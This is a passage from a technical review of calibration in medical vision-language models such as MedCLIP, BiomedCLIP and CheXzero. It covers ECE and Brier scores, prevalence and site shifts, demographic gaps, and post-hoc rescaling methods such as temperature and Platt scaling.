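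| Collection | Classes | Even split | MedCLIP's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDX | 2 | 50% | about 50.1% |
| RSNA18 | 3 | 33.3% | about 33.6% |
| APTOS | 5 | 20% | 20.0% to 20.1% |
| EyePACS | 5 | 20% | 20.0% to 20.1% |
| Messidor | 4 (the team left out one grade) | 25% | 25.0% to 25.1% |
| Messidor-2 | 5 | 20% | 20.0% to 20.1% |

MedCLIP gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes on all six collections. It was underconfident on X-rays because it classified more of them correctly than guessing would. It was overconfident on retina photographs, which were not in its training data, because it classified fewer of them correctly than guessing would.

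The most likely explanation is that the software applied the softmax to the cosine similarities without multiplying them by MedCLIP's logit scale, which Wang and colleagues started at about 14 and let training adjust. A confidence of 50.1% corresponds to a logit difference of 0.004. Without a scale, this would be a cosine gap of 0.004, which is small but believable. With a scale of 14, the typical gap would be only 0.0003, and MedCLIP would have to classify 79% of X-rays correctly from differences that small. Basu and colleagues also trained new prompts for MedCLIP with 14 loss functions, and its confidence on COVIDX, calculated from the published accuracy and ECE, stayed at 50.1% for all of them. That would be odd with a normal scale, but the published figures aren't enough to be certain.

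If the scale was missing, the ECE of 28.7% reflects how the evaluation was done more than how well MedCLIP is calibrated. The accuracy would still be correct, because the scale doesn't affect which class ranks first. However, restoring the scale wouldn't necessarily give good calibration. Multiplying a gap of 0.004 by 14 raises the confidence only from 50.1% to 51.4%. Reaching 79% for a typical image would require a scale of about 330.

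MedCLIP's graded training targets also discourage high confidence. Wang and colleagues score the overlap in findings between an image and a text from 0 to 1 and apply a softmax to the scores, so the best-matching text in a batch gets a target at most 2.72 times the target of the worst. If a model reproduced these targets perfectly, its confidence could not exceed 73% with two class prompts, 58% with three or 40% with five. It would therefore be underconfident on any task it performed very well, even at the right scale.

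Sharifdeen and colleagues present MedCLIP's X-ray results as an important counterexample to the idea that medical training leads to good calibration. They may be right, but these results are weak evidence until someone repeats the test with MedCLIP's own scale.

### How a poor classifier can have a low ECE

The zero-shot averages for diabetic retinopathy show why the ECE needs to appear next to the accuracy.

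| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 12.5% | 20.1% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 8.3% | 28.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 8.6% | 24.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 11.2% | 25.9% |
| MedCLIP | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| BiomedCLIP | 57.1% | 12.8% |
| PLIP | 57.3% | 14.5% |
| QuiltNet | 17.2% | 17.4% |

The ECE for QuiltNet is the mean of its four published values, because the average printed in the paper repeats its accuracy.

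MedCLIP has the lowest ECE of the eight models, but it is wrong more than 90% of the time. Its ECE is low because its accuracy is very low and its confidence is the lowest that the softmax allows. BiomedCLIP has a slightly higher ECE but is right six times as often. Picking a grade at random would be right about 21% of the time on these collections, and six of the eight models did worse.

PLIP's accuracy on APTOS, a set of retina photographs, needs checking before anyone relies on it. PLIP was trained on tissue images, yet its accuracy was 78.8% without any labelled retina photographs and 78.7% after training on 16 labelled examples per class.

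A model can achieve a perfect ECE without using the image. About 74% of the photographs in EyePACS show no retinopathy, so a program that predicted "no retinopathy" for every photograph with a confidence of 0.74 would have an ECE of zero, yet miss every case of the disease.

### What the ECE leaves out

Several of the ECE's weaknesses come from its bins. Levine and colleagues used 10 bins and Sharifdeen and colleagues used 20, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 500 X-rays and is right 80% of the time in every bin. With 10 bins of 50 images each, chance alone produces an average gap of about 4.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and with 20 bins of 25 images, the gap rises to about 6.4 points. A small study therefore can't distinguish an ECE of 5% from perfect calibration, and comparisons between studies that use different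 bins are unreliable.

Wide bins can also hide errors. Suppose a model gives half of its predictions a confidence of 0.91 and the other half 0.99, but is right 99% of the time in the first group and 91% in the second. With ten bins of equal width, all the predictions fall in the same bin, from 0.9 to 1. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero, although the model is more reliable when it is less confident.

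The adaptive calibration error (ACE) divides the predictions into bins with equal numbers of images and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. In this example, two such bins would each have a gap of 8 points. Equal counts matter for a model like BiomedCLIP on COVIDX, where an average confidence of 95% means that most predictions fall into the top few equal-width bins.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. In the earlier example with ten invented predictions, the gaps were 0.05 and 0.23, so the MCE is 0.23 and the ECE 0.16. A hospital might care about the MCE if one range of confidence triggers an important decision. But a bin with only three or four images can easily have a large gap by chance.

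A more basic problem is that some published MCEs are smaller than the corresponding ECEs, although the largest gap can't be smaller than a weighted average of all the gaps. Sharifdeen and colleagues list an ECE of 29.5% and an MCE of 16.7% for BiomedCLIP on RSNA18, and Basu and colleagues also report MCEs below ECEs. Perhaps the software multiplied each gap by the bin's share of the images before finding the largest. That would also explain why MedCLIP's zero-shot ECE and MCE are identical on every collection, since all its predictions would fall into one bin. Whatever the cause, these values are not maximum calibration errors as both papers use the term, so they don't show the worst case.

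### Rare diseases and the Brier score

The ECE weights every image equally, so good calibration on a common class can hide poor calibration on a rare one. It also uses only the highest probability for each image. If a model gives "no retinopathy" 0.80 and "severe retinopathy" 0.15, the ECE doesn't measure whether 15% of such patients have severe disease, which may be what the doctor most needs to know.

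MVC-Bench includes a class-wise ECE for models trained on labelled images. It groups the images by their true class, computes an ECE for each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size. For BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays, the ordinary ECE after training was 7.8% and the class-wise ECE was 14.3%.

That increase doesn't prove that the ordinary ECE missed poor calibration. The program that outputs "no retinopathy" with a confidence of 0.74 for everyone has an ordinary ECE of zero. But it is always right for healthy patients, which gives a gap of 0.26, and always wrong for patients with the disease, which gives a gap of 0.74. The weighted average is 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.38. Any calibrated model with confidence below 1 will have a class-wise error of this kind. The common class also often contributes most to the weighted average, so separate figures for each class would be more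 useful.

A more direct check takes one disease at a time. It groups all patients into bins by the probability the model gave that disease, even if another class scored higher, and counts how many in each bin have the disease. This shows whether about 15% of patients given a 15% probability of severe retinopathy actually have it.

The Brier score needs no bins and uses the probabilities of all the classes:

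Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic)²

Here N is the number of images, p_ic is the probability that the model gives to class c for image i, and y_ic is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction that gives a wrong class a probability of 1 scores 2. A model gets its best average score by outputting the true probabilities, so a developer can't improve that average by making the probabilities more cautious than the evidence warrants.

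The Brier score is better than the ECE for comparing MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP. Splitting the probability evenly across five classes always scores (1 − 0.2)² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80, whichever grade is correct. A hypothetical model that is right 57% of the time, like BiomedCLIP, and gives its chosen grade 0.70 and the other four 0.075 each would have an ECE of 13%, slightly worse than MedCLIP's average of 11.8%. Its Brier score would be 0.65, clearly better than the even split's 0.80.

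The Brier score improves when the probabilities become better calibrated, but also when the model separates the classes better. A hospital that sees the score change needs a reliability diagram or an ECE to tell which has happened. Sharifdeen and colleagues computed Brier scores for models trained on labelled images, so those scores don't describe zero-shot performance.

### Evidence from other groups

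Neither MVC-Bench nor the study by Basu and colleagues tested CheXzero, CT-CLIP or MedSigLIP. Both used a softmax over a list of classes, so their results may not apply to yes-or-no prompt pairs.

The tuberculosis test by Tong and colleagues comes closer, because it compared only two options, tuberculosis and normal. They didn't publish an ECE, but their results allow a rough estimate. Even at a cut-off of 0.020, BiomedCLIP missed about 28 of the 101 tuberculosis cases, so it must have given those patients a probability above 0.98 of being normal. It did the same for about 82 of the roughly 98 healthy patients. So roughly a quarter of the X-rays it rated more than 98% likely to be normal came from patients with tuberculosis. Half of the patients in this test had the disease, so the share would be much lower in ordinary screening.

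These counts also set a minimum for the ECE. About 110 predictions had a confidence above 0.98, and the remaining 89 had at least 0.5, because confidence here is the larger of two probabilities. The average confidence was therefore at least 76.5%, while the accuracy at the usual cut-off was 65.3%, so the ECE must be at least 11% whatever bins are used. The test is small and covers only one disease, but it comes from a different research group and agrees with BiomedCLIP's overconfidence on COVIDX and RSNA18.

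*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) tested four frozen models on skin images, including BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP. It measured how often a short list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, which is different from the ECE but can hide the same kind of failure. When one existing method built the lists from BiomedCLIP's probabilities, 96.4% of them contained the correct diagnosis, but only 77.0% did for patients with actinic keratosis, a rough patch of skin that can turn into cancer. In one such case, confirmed by a tissue sample, BiomedCLIP gave its highest probability to an ordinary mole, and the list left out keratosis.

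## What changes when the hospital, scanner or patients change

The calibration errors in the previous section were measured on particular collections of images, and a hospital that adopts one of these models will use it on different images. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. For a conventional classifier, it means that the new images differ from the labelled images used to train it. A zero-shot classifier has no labelled training images, so the comparison is with the images and texts used to train its encoders. CheXzero was trained on X-rays and reports from one Boston hospital, and BiomedCLIP on figures and captions from scientific papers. An X-ray from a hospital in Hanoi may differ a great deal from both sets of training images.

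Adjusting a model on labelled images from one hospital adds a second possible source of mismatch when the model is used elsewhere. Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero on X-rays from Boston and chose its cut-offs on X-rays from Stanford. A Spanish hospital that adopts the model with those cut-offs should therefore consider how its own X-rays differ from both sets. The same applies to a temperature, a learned prompt or anything else that a developer has adjusted on labelled images.

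### Where each change enters the calculation

With two class prompts, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·v·(u₁ − u₂)))

where s is the logit scale, v is the image embedding, and u₁ and u₂ are the embeddings of the prompts. Four kinds of change affect this calculation in different ways.

| What changes | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image appearance | v moves, so the score changes | A new scanner produces darker X-rays |
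| Prevalence | The formula gives the same score, but the correct probability is different | The model moves from a chest clinic to a screening programme |
| Label definitions and vocabulary | The score stays the same unless someone rewrites the prompts, but the labels used to check it change | One hospital counts suspected pneumonia and another only confirmed cases |
| Patient groups | Both v and the prevalence can differ between groups, and the mix of groups changes | The new hospital has more elderly patients |

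A move to a new hospital usually involves several of these at once.

### The same score at a different prevalence

Prevalence is the share of patients who have a disease, written π below. Bayes' rule separates what the image contributes from what the population contributes:

P(disease | image) / P(no disease | image) = [p(image | disease) / p(image | no disease)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The softmax over two prompts gives both the same prior probability, so an ideal model's score p reflects only the first factor on the right. To get the patient's actual odds of disease, the hospital has to multiply by the second:

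odds of disease = [p / (1 − p)] × [π / (1 − π)]

A score of 0.88 corresponds to odds of about 7.4 to 1. If 5% of patients have the disease, π / (1 − π) is 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.39, so the probability is 0.39 / 1.39 = 0.28. If half of the patients have the disease, the ratio is 1 and the probability is 0.88.

| Prevalence | Probability of disease at a score of 0.88 |
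|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.07 |

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose a model gives 88% of sick patients a score of 0.88 and the other 12% a score of 0.12, and does the reverse for healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, the results are:

| Prevalence | Sick patients scoring 0.88 | Healthy patients scoring 0.88 | Share of these who are sick |
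|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 440 | 60 | 88% |
| 5% | 44 | 114 | 28% |

The model correctly identifies 88% of the sick patients and 88% of the healthy ones in both populations, so its AUC is also the same. A study that reports only the AUC at each of two hospitals can't reveal this problem.

The usual expected calibration error (ECE) can also miss it. At 5% prevalence, the model predicts "disease" with a confidence of 0.88 for 158 patients and is right about 44 of them. It predicts "no disease" with the same confidence for 842 patients and is right about 836. All 1,000 predictions fall into the same confidence bin, which has an accuracy of 88%, so the overconfidence about disease cancels the underconfidence about its absence and the ECE is zero. Grouping the patients who scored 0.88 for disease separately from those who scored 0.12 gives an average error of 19 percentage points in the probability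 of disease. Real scores are less symmetrical, so the cancellation will rarely be complete, but a low ECE at a hospital where few patients have the disease is weak evidence that a disease probability of 0.88 can be trusted.

If the probabilities were calibrated at one hospital, the correction also has to remove that hospital's prevalence:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

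Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate in an emergency department where 30% of the patients who get an X-ray have pneumonia. An X-ray given a probability of 0.60 there would have a probability of 0.07 in a clinic where 2% have pneumonia. To correct the probabilities when there are more than two classes, the hospital multiplies each class's probability by its new prevalence, divides by its old one, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

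All of this assumes that images of each class look the same in both populations, which can easily be false. People who come to a screening programme tend to have milder disease than people in an emergency department, so their X-rays show fainter signs. The group without pneumonia can also differ, because it includes everyone from people with clear lungs to people with heart failure. Suppose scores near 0.88 occur in 22% of patients with pneumonia and 3% of those without it, a ratio of 7.3. If the new hospital has many heart failure patients whose X-rays resemble pneumonia, 6% of patients without pneumonia might get such scores. At 5% prevalence, the formula would still give a probability of 0.28, but the correct probability would be 0.16.

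### Scanners, noise and blur

A new scanner changes the image embedding. In the simplest case, it adds roughly the same vector d to every embedding, which changes every patient's logit difference by the same amount, s·d·(u₁ − u₂). The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the scores do. If the gap between the two cosines falls by 0.02 for everyone, then at a logit scale of 100, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.50 and a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88.

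A hospital would have trouble distinguishing a change in the scanner from a change in prevalence using the scores alone. If the average pneumonia score rises in January, the cause could be an outbreak or a scanner software update. The hospital could find out which by checking some of the diagnoses.

Noise and blur can hide the signs of disease, which harms the ranking too. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tested this by artificially damaging blood cell images, mammograms, chest X-rays, retina photographs and retinal scans. It applied seven kinds of damage, including random noise, motion blur, altered contrast and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. It also used an existing set of damaged medical images at low resolution.

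The measure expresses a model's error rate on damaged images as a percentage of the original CLIP's error rate on the same images, so a score of 90 means the model makes 90% as many errors as CLIP. With scores averaged over the kinds of damage, MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and a newer model, UniMed-CLIP, beat CLIP in only 15 of 30 comparisons. All three did worse than CLIP on retina photographs in both sets.

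These values, however, reflect both how accurate a model was to begin with and how much accuracy it lost. On retina photographs from the new set, BiomedCLIP made 3.6 times as many errors as CLIP before the images were damaged and 3.7 times as many afterwards, so the high ratio mostly reflects its poor initial accuracy rather than fragility. On the new set's blood cells, its accuracy fell only from 8.6% to 8.3%, but it had little accuracy to lose.

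MedCLIP's results on the low-resolution chest X-rays are more informative, because the model did well on the undamaged images.

| Chest X-rays | MedCLIP's errors (CLIP = 100) |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 45 |
| Altered brightness | 47 |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 82 |
| Zoom blur | 84 |
| Gaussian noise | 90 |
| Pixelation | 102 |
| Motion blur | 109 |
| Altered contrast | 113 |

MedCLIP made fewer than half as many errors as CLIP on undamaged X-rays and kept this advantage when the brightness changed. It did worse than CLIP when the images had motion blur or altered contrast. Patient movement during the exposure could therefore cancel the benefit of training on medical data.

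Imam and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results can't show whether the models also became less confident as they became less accurate, as a doctor would want with a blurred X-ray. Because the images were damaged artificially, the results are also only indirect evidence about real differences between scanners or between laboratories' tissue stains.

### Different labels for the same disease

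Suppose a model gives each of 100 X-rays a pneumonia probability close to 0.80, and two hospitals label those same X-rays. One hospital counts every case in which the radiologist suspected pneumonia and finds 80. The other counts only cases that later tests confirmed and finds 55. The model's probabilities for these X-rays are well calibrated by the first hospital's definition but about 25 percentage points too high by the second's.

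A prompt's logit reflects how the radiologists in the training data used its words. If the training reports came from Boston doctors who write "opacity" for almost any hazy area, the prompt "lung opacity" will keep that broad meaning at a hospital where doctors reserve the word for particular cases. The new hospital can rewrite the prompt, but then it has to check the calibration again.

Labels that software extracts from reports contain errors of their own. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time will appear to be right only about 89% of the time, so a well-calibrated confidence of 0.99 will look too high.

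Sadman, Zulkernine and Kwan (2025), in *Interpreting Biomedical VLMs on High-Imbalance Out-of-Distributions*, tested BiomedCLIP on 7,470 chest X-rays from two hospital systems in Indiana. The labels came from CheXbert, a program with a reported accuracy of 80%, which sorted the X-ray reports into 14 categories. The categories were very unequal in size, with about 2,400 cases of "no finding" and 20 of pneumothorax. Without training on these images, BiomedCLIP overpredicted every category, and few of its positive predictions for rare diseases were correct.

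Equal priors would produce exactly this pattern. Pneumothorax appeared in at most about 0.5% of the cases. At that prevalence, even if the model were otherwise ideal, a score of 0.88 would correspond to a probability below 4%, so a cut-off that suits a balanced test set would produce mostly false alarms. The unfamiliar images may have made the results worse, but the two causes can't be separated in this study.

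Sadman and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the output of BiomedCLIP's unchanged image encoder. It performed about as well overall as retraining the whole encoder and was better at detecting rare diseases. The encoder's output therefore contained useful information about these X-rays that was missed when classifying with text prompts. However, the test set was a fifth of the data and probably contained only about four cases of pneumothorax. The study reports precision, F1 and several ranking measures, but not calibration.

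### Patients who differ from the average

A model can be well calibrated for a hospital's patients as a whole but badly calibrated for each age group. Suppose 90% of patients under 60 who score 0.80 have the disease, but only 50% of older patients with that score do. At a hospital where younger patients make up three-quarters of those with this score, 80% of the whole group have the disease, so the score looks accurate. At a hospital where younger patients make up only a quarter, 60% have the disease. The model is overconfident there, even though the disease rate at that score within each age group is the same at both hospitals.

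Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the exact condition for avoiding this. They assume that a given image implies the same probability of disease at both hospitals and that only the mix of images differs. Under these assumptions, calibration carries over if and only if the images that receive a given score have the same average probability of disease at both hospitals. In the example, the average falls from 80% to 60%, so the condition fails.

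The condition can hold even when the images differ. Dong and colleagues construct a case in which two populations have clearly different images but the classifier's calibration error is the same in both. A classifier may therefore keep the same calibration error at a hospital with unfamiliar scanners and patients. The theorem applies to classifiers in general, but it doesn't cover a change in prevalence, which alters the probability of disease for the same image.

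Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study comparing patient groups for a CLIP-style medical model, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They tested CheXzero on chest X-rays from three American collections, one Spanish and one Vietnamese, using prompts such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". They used validation images to choose one cut-off per finding, and compared how often the model missed disease in different groups.

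On 666 CheXpert X-rays, CheXzero ranked patients about as well as radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.938 for pleural effusion. But its miss rate varied more between patient groups than the radiologists' did. On the much larger MIMIC collection, the model classified sick patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. Among women, this error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

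The results for PadChest, the Spanish collection, were more extreme. The share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of the 48. Some of these gaps probably reflect very small groups. The largest was 100 points, for breathing tubes in the neck. The model missed every case in one age group and none in the other, but only 163 images of any age showed such a tube. The p-values for CheXpert also look far too small, including one around 10⁻²⁰⁶ from 666 X-rays. They may come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same patients as if each were new data.

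Differences in prevalence alone can't explain these gaps. If sick patients' X-rays looked the same in every group, one cut-off would miss the same share of cases in each, however common the disease. Apart from chance and labelling errors, the gaps therefore suggest that the assumption behind the odds formula doesn't hold across groups. Yang and colleagues also found that both the prevalence of findings and the image embeddings differed significantly between groups in MIMIC. In a separate test, a simple classifier predicted patients' sex from CheXzero's embeddings with an AUC of 0.92 and identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

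The study didn't measure calibration, and unequal miss rates don't prove that the probabilities are wrong. If younger patients tend to have milder disease, an accurate model should give them lower probabilities, and a single cut-off would miss more of them. Testing calibration would require comparing how often young and old patients with the same score have the disease.

Yang and colleagues also tried naming the group in the prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that conventional chest X-ray classifiers, which aren't trained on text, also underdiagnose women and Black patients, with the largest effect in people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

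### One frozen model on four retina collections

Sharifdeen and colleagues used four retina collections in MVC-Bench, and the separate results for each are direct evidence that zero-shot calibration depends on the site.

| Collection | BiomedCLIP accuracy | BiomedCLIP ECE | PLIP ECE | QuiltNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 54.6% | 18.7% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| EyePACS | 70.5% | 16.2% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
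| Messidor | 45.7% | 8.9% | 2.8% | 26.7% |
| Messidor-2 | 57.6% | 7.4% | 14.7% | 7.9% |

BiomedCLIP's expected calibration error (ECE) is 2.5 times as high on APTOS as on Messidor-2. PLIP's ECE ranges from 2.8% to 29.2%, so a clinic that chose PLIP for its excellent result on Messidor could have had the worst ECE in the table if its patients resembled those in EyePACS.

The collections differ in their cameras, patients, prevalence and, for Messidor, the number of grades, so these results can't isolate a cause. But prevalence probably matters a great deal. About 74% of the EyePACS photographs show no retinopathy. On Messidor-2, seven of the eight trained versions of MedCLIP had an accuracy of exactly 58.31%, as they would if they gave every photograph the most common grade, so that grade seems to make up about 58% of the collection. BiomedCLIP's accuracy was slightly below these shares on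 both collections. Much of the difference in its accuracy could therefore come from the share of healthy eyes.

Calibration gets worse if confidence doesn't change with prevalence. Sharifdeen and colleagues don't list BiomedCLIP's average confidence for these collections, but a constant average of about 54.5% would fit all four results. BiomedCLIP would then be underconfident on EyePACS, where most eyes are healthy, and overconfident on Messidor.

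### Taking a learned prompt to a new site

MVC-Bench's formal shift experiments test learned prompts, not zero-shot models. Sharifdeen and colleagues trained the prompts on 16 labelled images per class from one collection (Messidor for retina photographs, RSNA18 for X-rays and PanNuke for tissue) and tested them on other collections. The average ECE was higher on the new collections in all 12 combinations of model and image type. It rose from 4.4% to 33.7% for CLIP ViT-B/16 on retina photographs and from 6.2% to 28.2% for QuiltNet on tissue, but only from 7.8% to 9.0% for BiomedCLIP on X-rays.

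BiomedCLIP looks more stable than it was because the averages before and after the move cover different collections. The 7.8% before the move is an average over COVIDX and RSNA18, while the 9.0% after it is for COVIDX alone. On COVIDX, accuracy was 83.3% with prompts learned from COVIDX and 74.6% with prompts learned from RSNA18.

Because the comparison uses the same test images, the table can also include the zero-shot results. It covers BiomedCLIP and, for tissue, the two pathology models. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the ECE.

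| Model and test images | Zero-shot | Prompt learned elsewhere | Prompt learned on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, COVIDX | 84.4%, 10.7% | 74.6%, 9.0% | 83.3%, 7.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, APTOS | 54.6%, 18.7% | 50.2%, 23.7% | 77.3%, 2.5% |
| BiomedCLIP, EyePACS | 70.5%, 16.2% | 68.8%, 9.0% | 74.1%, 1.5% |
| BiomedCLIP, Messidor-2 | 57.6%, 7.4% | 59.4%, 12.5% | 63.0%, 6.4% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 80.7%, 6.2% | 65.2%, 24.4% | 90.7%, 4.9% |
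| PLIP, Kather | 57.7%, 16.4% | 40.5%, 12.8% | 87.0%, 4.1% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 53.4%, 19.9% | 47.4%, 41.3% | 89.8%, 5.3% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 60.3%, 4.2% | 45.5%, 15.0% | 91.6%, 1.5% |

A prompt learned on the same collection had the lowest ECE in every row. But a prompt learned on a different collection was less accurate than the hand-written prompt in seven of the eight rows and had a higher ECE in five. For these models, a hospital without its own labelled images would usually have done better with the hand-written prompt than with one learned elsewhere.

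That advice doesn't apply to models that can barely do the task. CLIP ViT-B/16 had a zero-shot accuracy below 8% on APTOS, EyePACS and Messidor-2, and prompts trained on Messidor raised it to between 29% and 41%. Some collections also have different classes, so part of the damage in the table may come from using a prompt with classes it wasn't trained on.

MedCLIP's ECE on COVIDX was almost the same with a local prompt (29.3%) as with one from RSNA18 (29.0%). MedCLIP gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, so its confidence can barely change, and the similar ECEs are not evidence of robustness.

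Sharifdeen and colleagues also asked whether a hospital could pick a calibration method by testing it at the original site. They ranked seven methods by ECE at the original site and again at each new site, then compared the two rankings in 30 tests using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same and -1 when it reverses. The average correlation was -0.06. Seventeen were negative and 13 were positive, none of them significantly.

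The lack of significant results means little by itself, because with seven methods a test reaches significance only if about 17 or 18 of the 21 pairs keep their order. The near-zero average is better evidence that the original ranking was of little use. The rankings may also contain mistakes. For two of the seven methods, the published in-domain results on all four retina collections are identical for MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

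### Does learning from language make a model robust?

Radford and colleagues found that the original CLIP lost less accuracy than conventional networks when the test images changed from ordinary photographs to, for example, sketches of the same objects. One explanation is that a classifier trained on labels can rely on quirks of its training set, which a zero-shot model was never fitted to. In the comparison with borrowed prompts, hand-written prompts usually kept more accuracy than prompts fitted to another collection, which fits this explanation.

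The medical evidence is mixed. CT-CLIP ranked patients clearly less well on American scans than on scans from the Istanbul hospital that supplied its training data, while CheXzero still ranked patients fairly well for most of the findings tested in PadChest.

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero more directly with a conventional classifier trained on labels. The two were almost equally good at recognising X-rays without findings in MIMIC, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on MIMIC, which comes from the hospital that supplied CheXzero's training data. The conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. If learning from reports made these gaps more robust to a change of hospital, CheXzero should have had the advantage at the new hospitals too.

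Varied training data may matter more than the use of language. CLIP's training pairs came from across the internet, while CheXzero's medical training data came from a single hospital. Imam and colleagues also believe that variety matters more than quantity. They trained BiomedCLIP further on a tenth of the labelled, undamaged training images from all five image types. On damaged chest X-rays, its error score, measured against 100 for CLIP, fell from 98 to 78 in one set and from 115 to 61 in the other. On retina photographs, it still made about a third more errors than CLIP in both sets. The experiment doesn't test their explanation, because it changed the amount of training data and not its variety.

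None of these comparisons measured calibration, so a model could do well in all of them and still give misleading probabilities at a hospital with a different disease prevalence.

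## Rescaling the scores after training

A hospital that has labelled some of its own images can use them to correct a model's probabilities without retraining either encoder. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number, T.

1. The hospital collects images whose correct class it knows, and keeps them separate from the images it will use to test the result.
2. The software computes their logits with the prompts that the hospital plans to use.
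3. It searches for the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy, the same logarithmic penalty that CLIP's training uses.
4. For every later patient, it divides the logits by T before applying the softmax.

The earlier X-ray had logits of 30 for pneumonia and 28 for pleural effusion, which give a pneumonia probability of 0.88. Dividing the logits by T = 1.5 gives 20 and 18.7, and the probability falls to 0.79.

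The search might settle on 1.5 if, for example, the hospital has 100 labelled X-rays, the leading class is ahead by 2 in each, and the model classifies 79 of them correctly. The average cross-entropy is then 0.547 at T = 1, 0.514 at T = 1.5 and 0.554 at T = 3. It is lowest where the stated probability matches the accuracy, here 79%. Dividing by 1.5 is the same as lowering the logit scale from 100 to about 67. A T below 1 raises the scale and makes the model more confident.

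T can't change the predicted class: if z₁ > z₂ and T is positive, then z₁/T > z₂/T, and the softmax keeps that order.

### What a single number can't repair

Suppose the cosine similarity between the prompt "no pneumonia" and every X-ray is 0.03 too high. At a scale of 100, this lowers every patient's logit difference by 3. The table shows how the possible corrections affect two equally large groups of patients.

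| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with pneumonia | 88% | 12% |
| Original score | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Score with the best temperature, 3.75 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Score after adding 3 to the logit difference | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The best temperature moves both scores towards 0.5, but group A still appears more likely to be healthy than sick, because no positive T can raise a score from below 0.5 to above it. Adding 3 to the log-odds corrects the scores of both groups exactly.

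BiomedCLIP seems to have an error of this kind, since Tong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 0.076 for pneumonia. With that cut-off, BiomedCLIP's F1 was slightly above the 0.880 of a conventional network trained on labelled X-rays. Temperature scaling couldn't have produced this improvement.

Temperature scaling also cannot correct calibration errors that differ between classes. Suppose a two-class model is right 70% of the time when it predicts pneumonia with 0.90 confidence, and 90% of the time when it predicts normal with 0.70 confidence. The first confidence should fall and the second should rise, but changing T moves both in the same direction.

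Raising T also can't lower confidence below an even split across the classes, so no temperature can calibrate the zero-shot models that did worse than guessing on retina photographs.

### Methods with more freedom

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older type of classifier, adds an offset. For a pair of prompts with logit difference d, it fits two numbers, a and b:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·d + b)))

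Here a replaces 1/T, and b shifts every patient's logit difference by the same amount. This shift can correct for a prompt that matches too well. Because b also depends on the prevalence in the labelled sample, the hospital has to adjust it when the prevalence changes. If the prompts were otherwise ideal and 2% of patients had the disease, the fit would give a = 1 and b = ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.9.

With more than two classes, the software can divide the logits by the temperature T and then add a separate offset for each class. One offset can stay at zero because adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so five classes need four offsets and T. Unlike T alone, these offsets can change the predicted class.

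Isotonic regression sorts the labelled patients by score and finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the score rises, without assuming a formula that links the two. Suppose five equally large groups, in order of score, have disease frequencies of 5%, 20%, 15%, 40% and 70%. The second and third are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 17.5%. The resulting step function can follow almost any pattern of over- and underconfidence, but every step needs enough cases. Levine and colleagues tried isotonic regression on CLIP with labelled photographs, and it reduced miscalibration considerably.

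Labelled photographs are cheap, and each class usually has plenty of them. A disease with 2% prevalence is different, because 1,000 labelled X-rays contain only about 20 cases. The uncertainty of an offset depends mostly on this smaller number. Its standard error is roughly

√(1/cases + 1/non-cases) = √(1/20 + 1/980) = 0.23

The 95% range extends about twice that far in either direction, so the odds could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 1.56. A patient with a true probability of 0.10 could be given anything from 0.07 to 0.15. With 4,000 X-rays and 80 cases, the range narrows to 0.08 to 0.12. Both ranges are optimistic because they treat a as already known.

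| Method | Numbers to fit | Rough requirement at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | A few hundred X-rays, but no correction for prevalence |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 4,000 X-rays, including 80 cases |
| Offset for each class | As many as there are classes, including T | Enough X-rays to include about 80 cases of the rarest class |
| Isotonic regression | One for each step | 10,000 X-rays for ten steps with 20 cases each |

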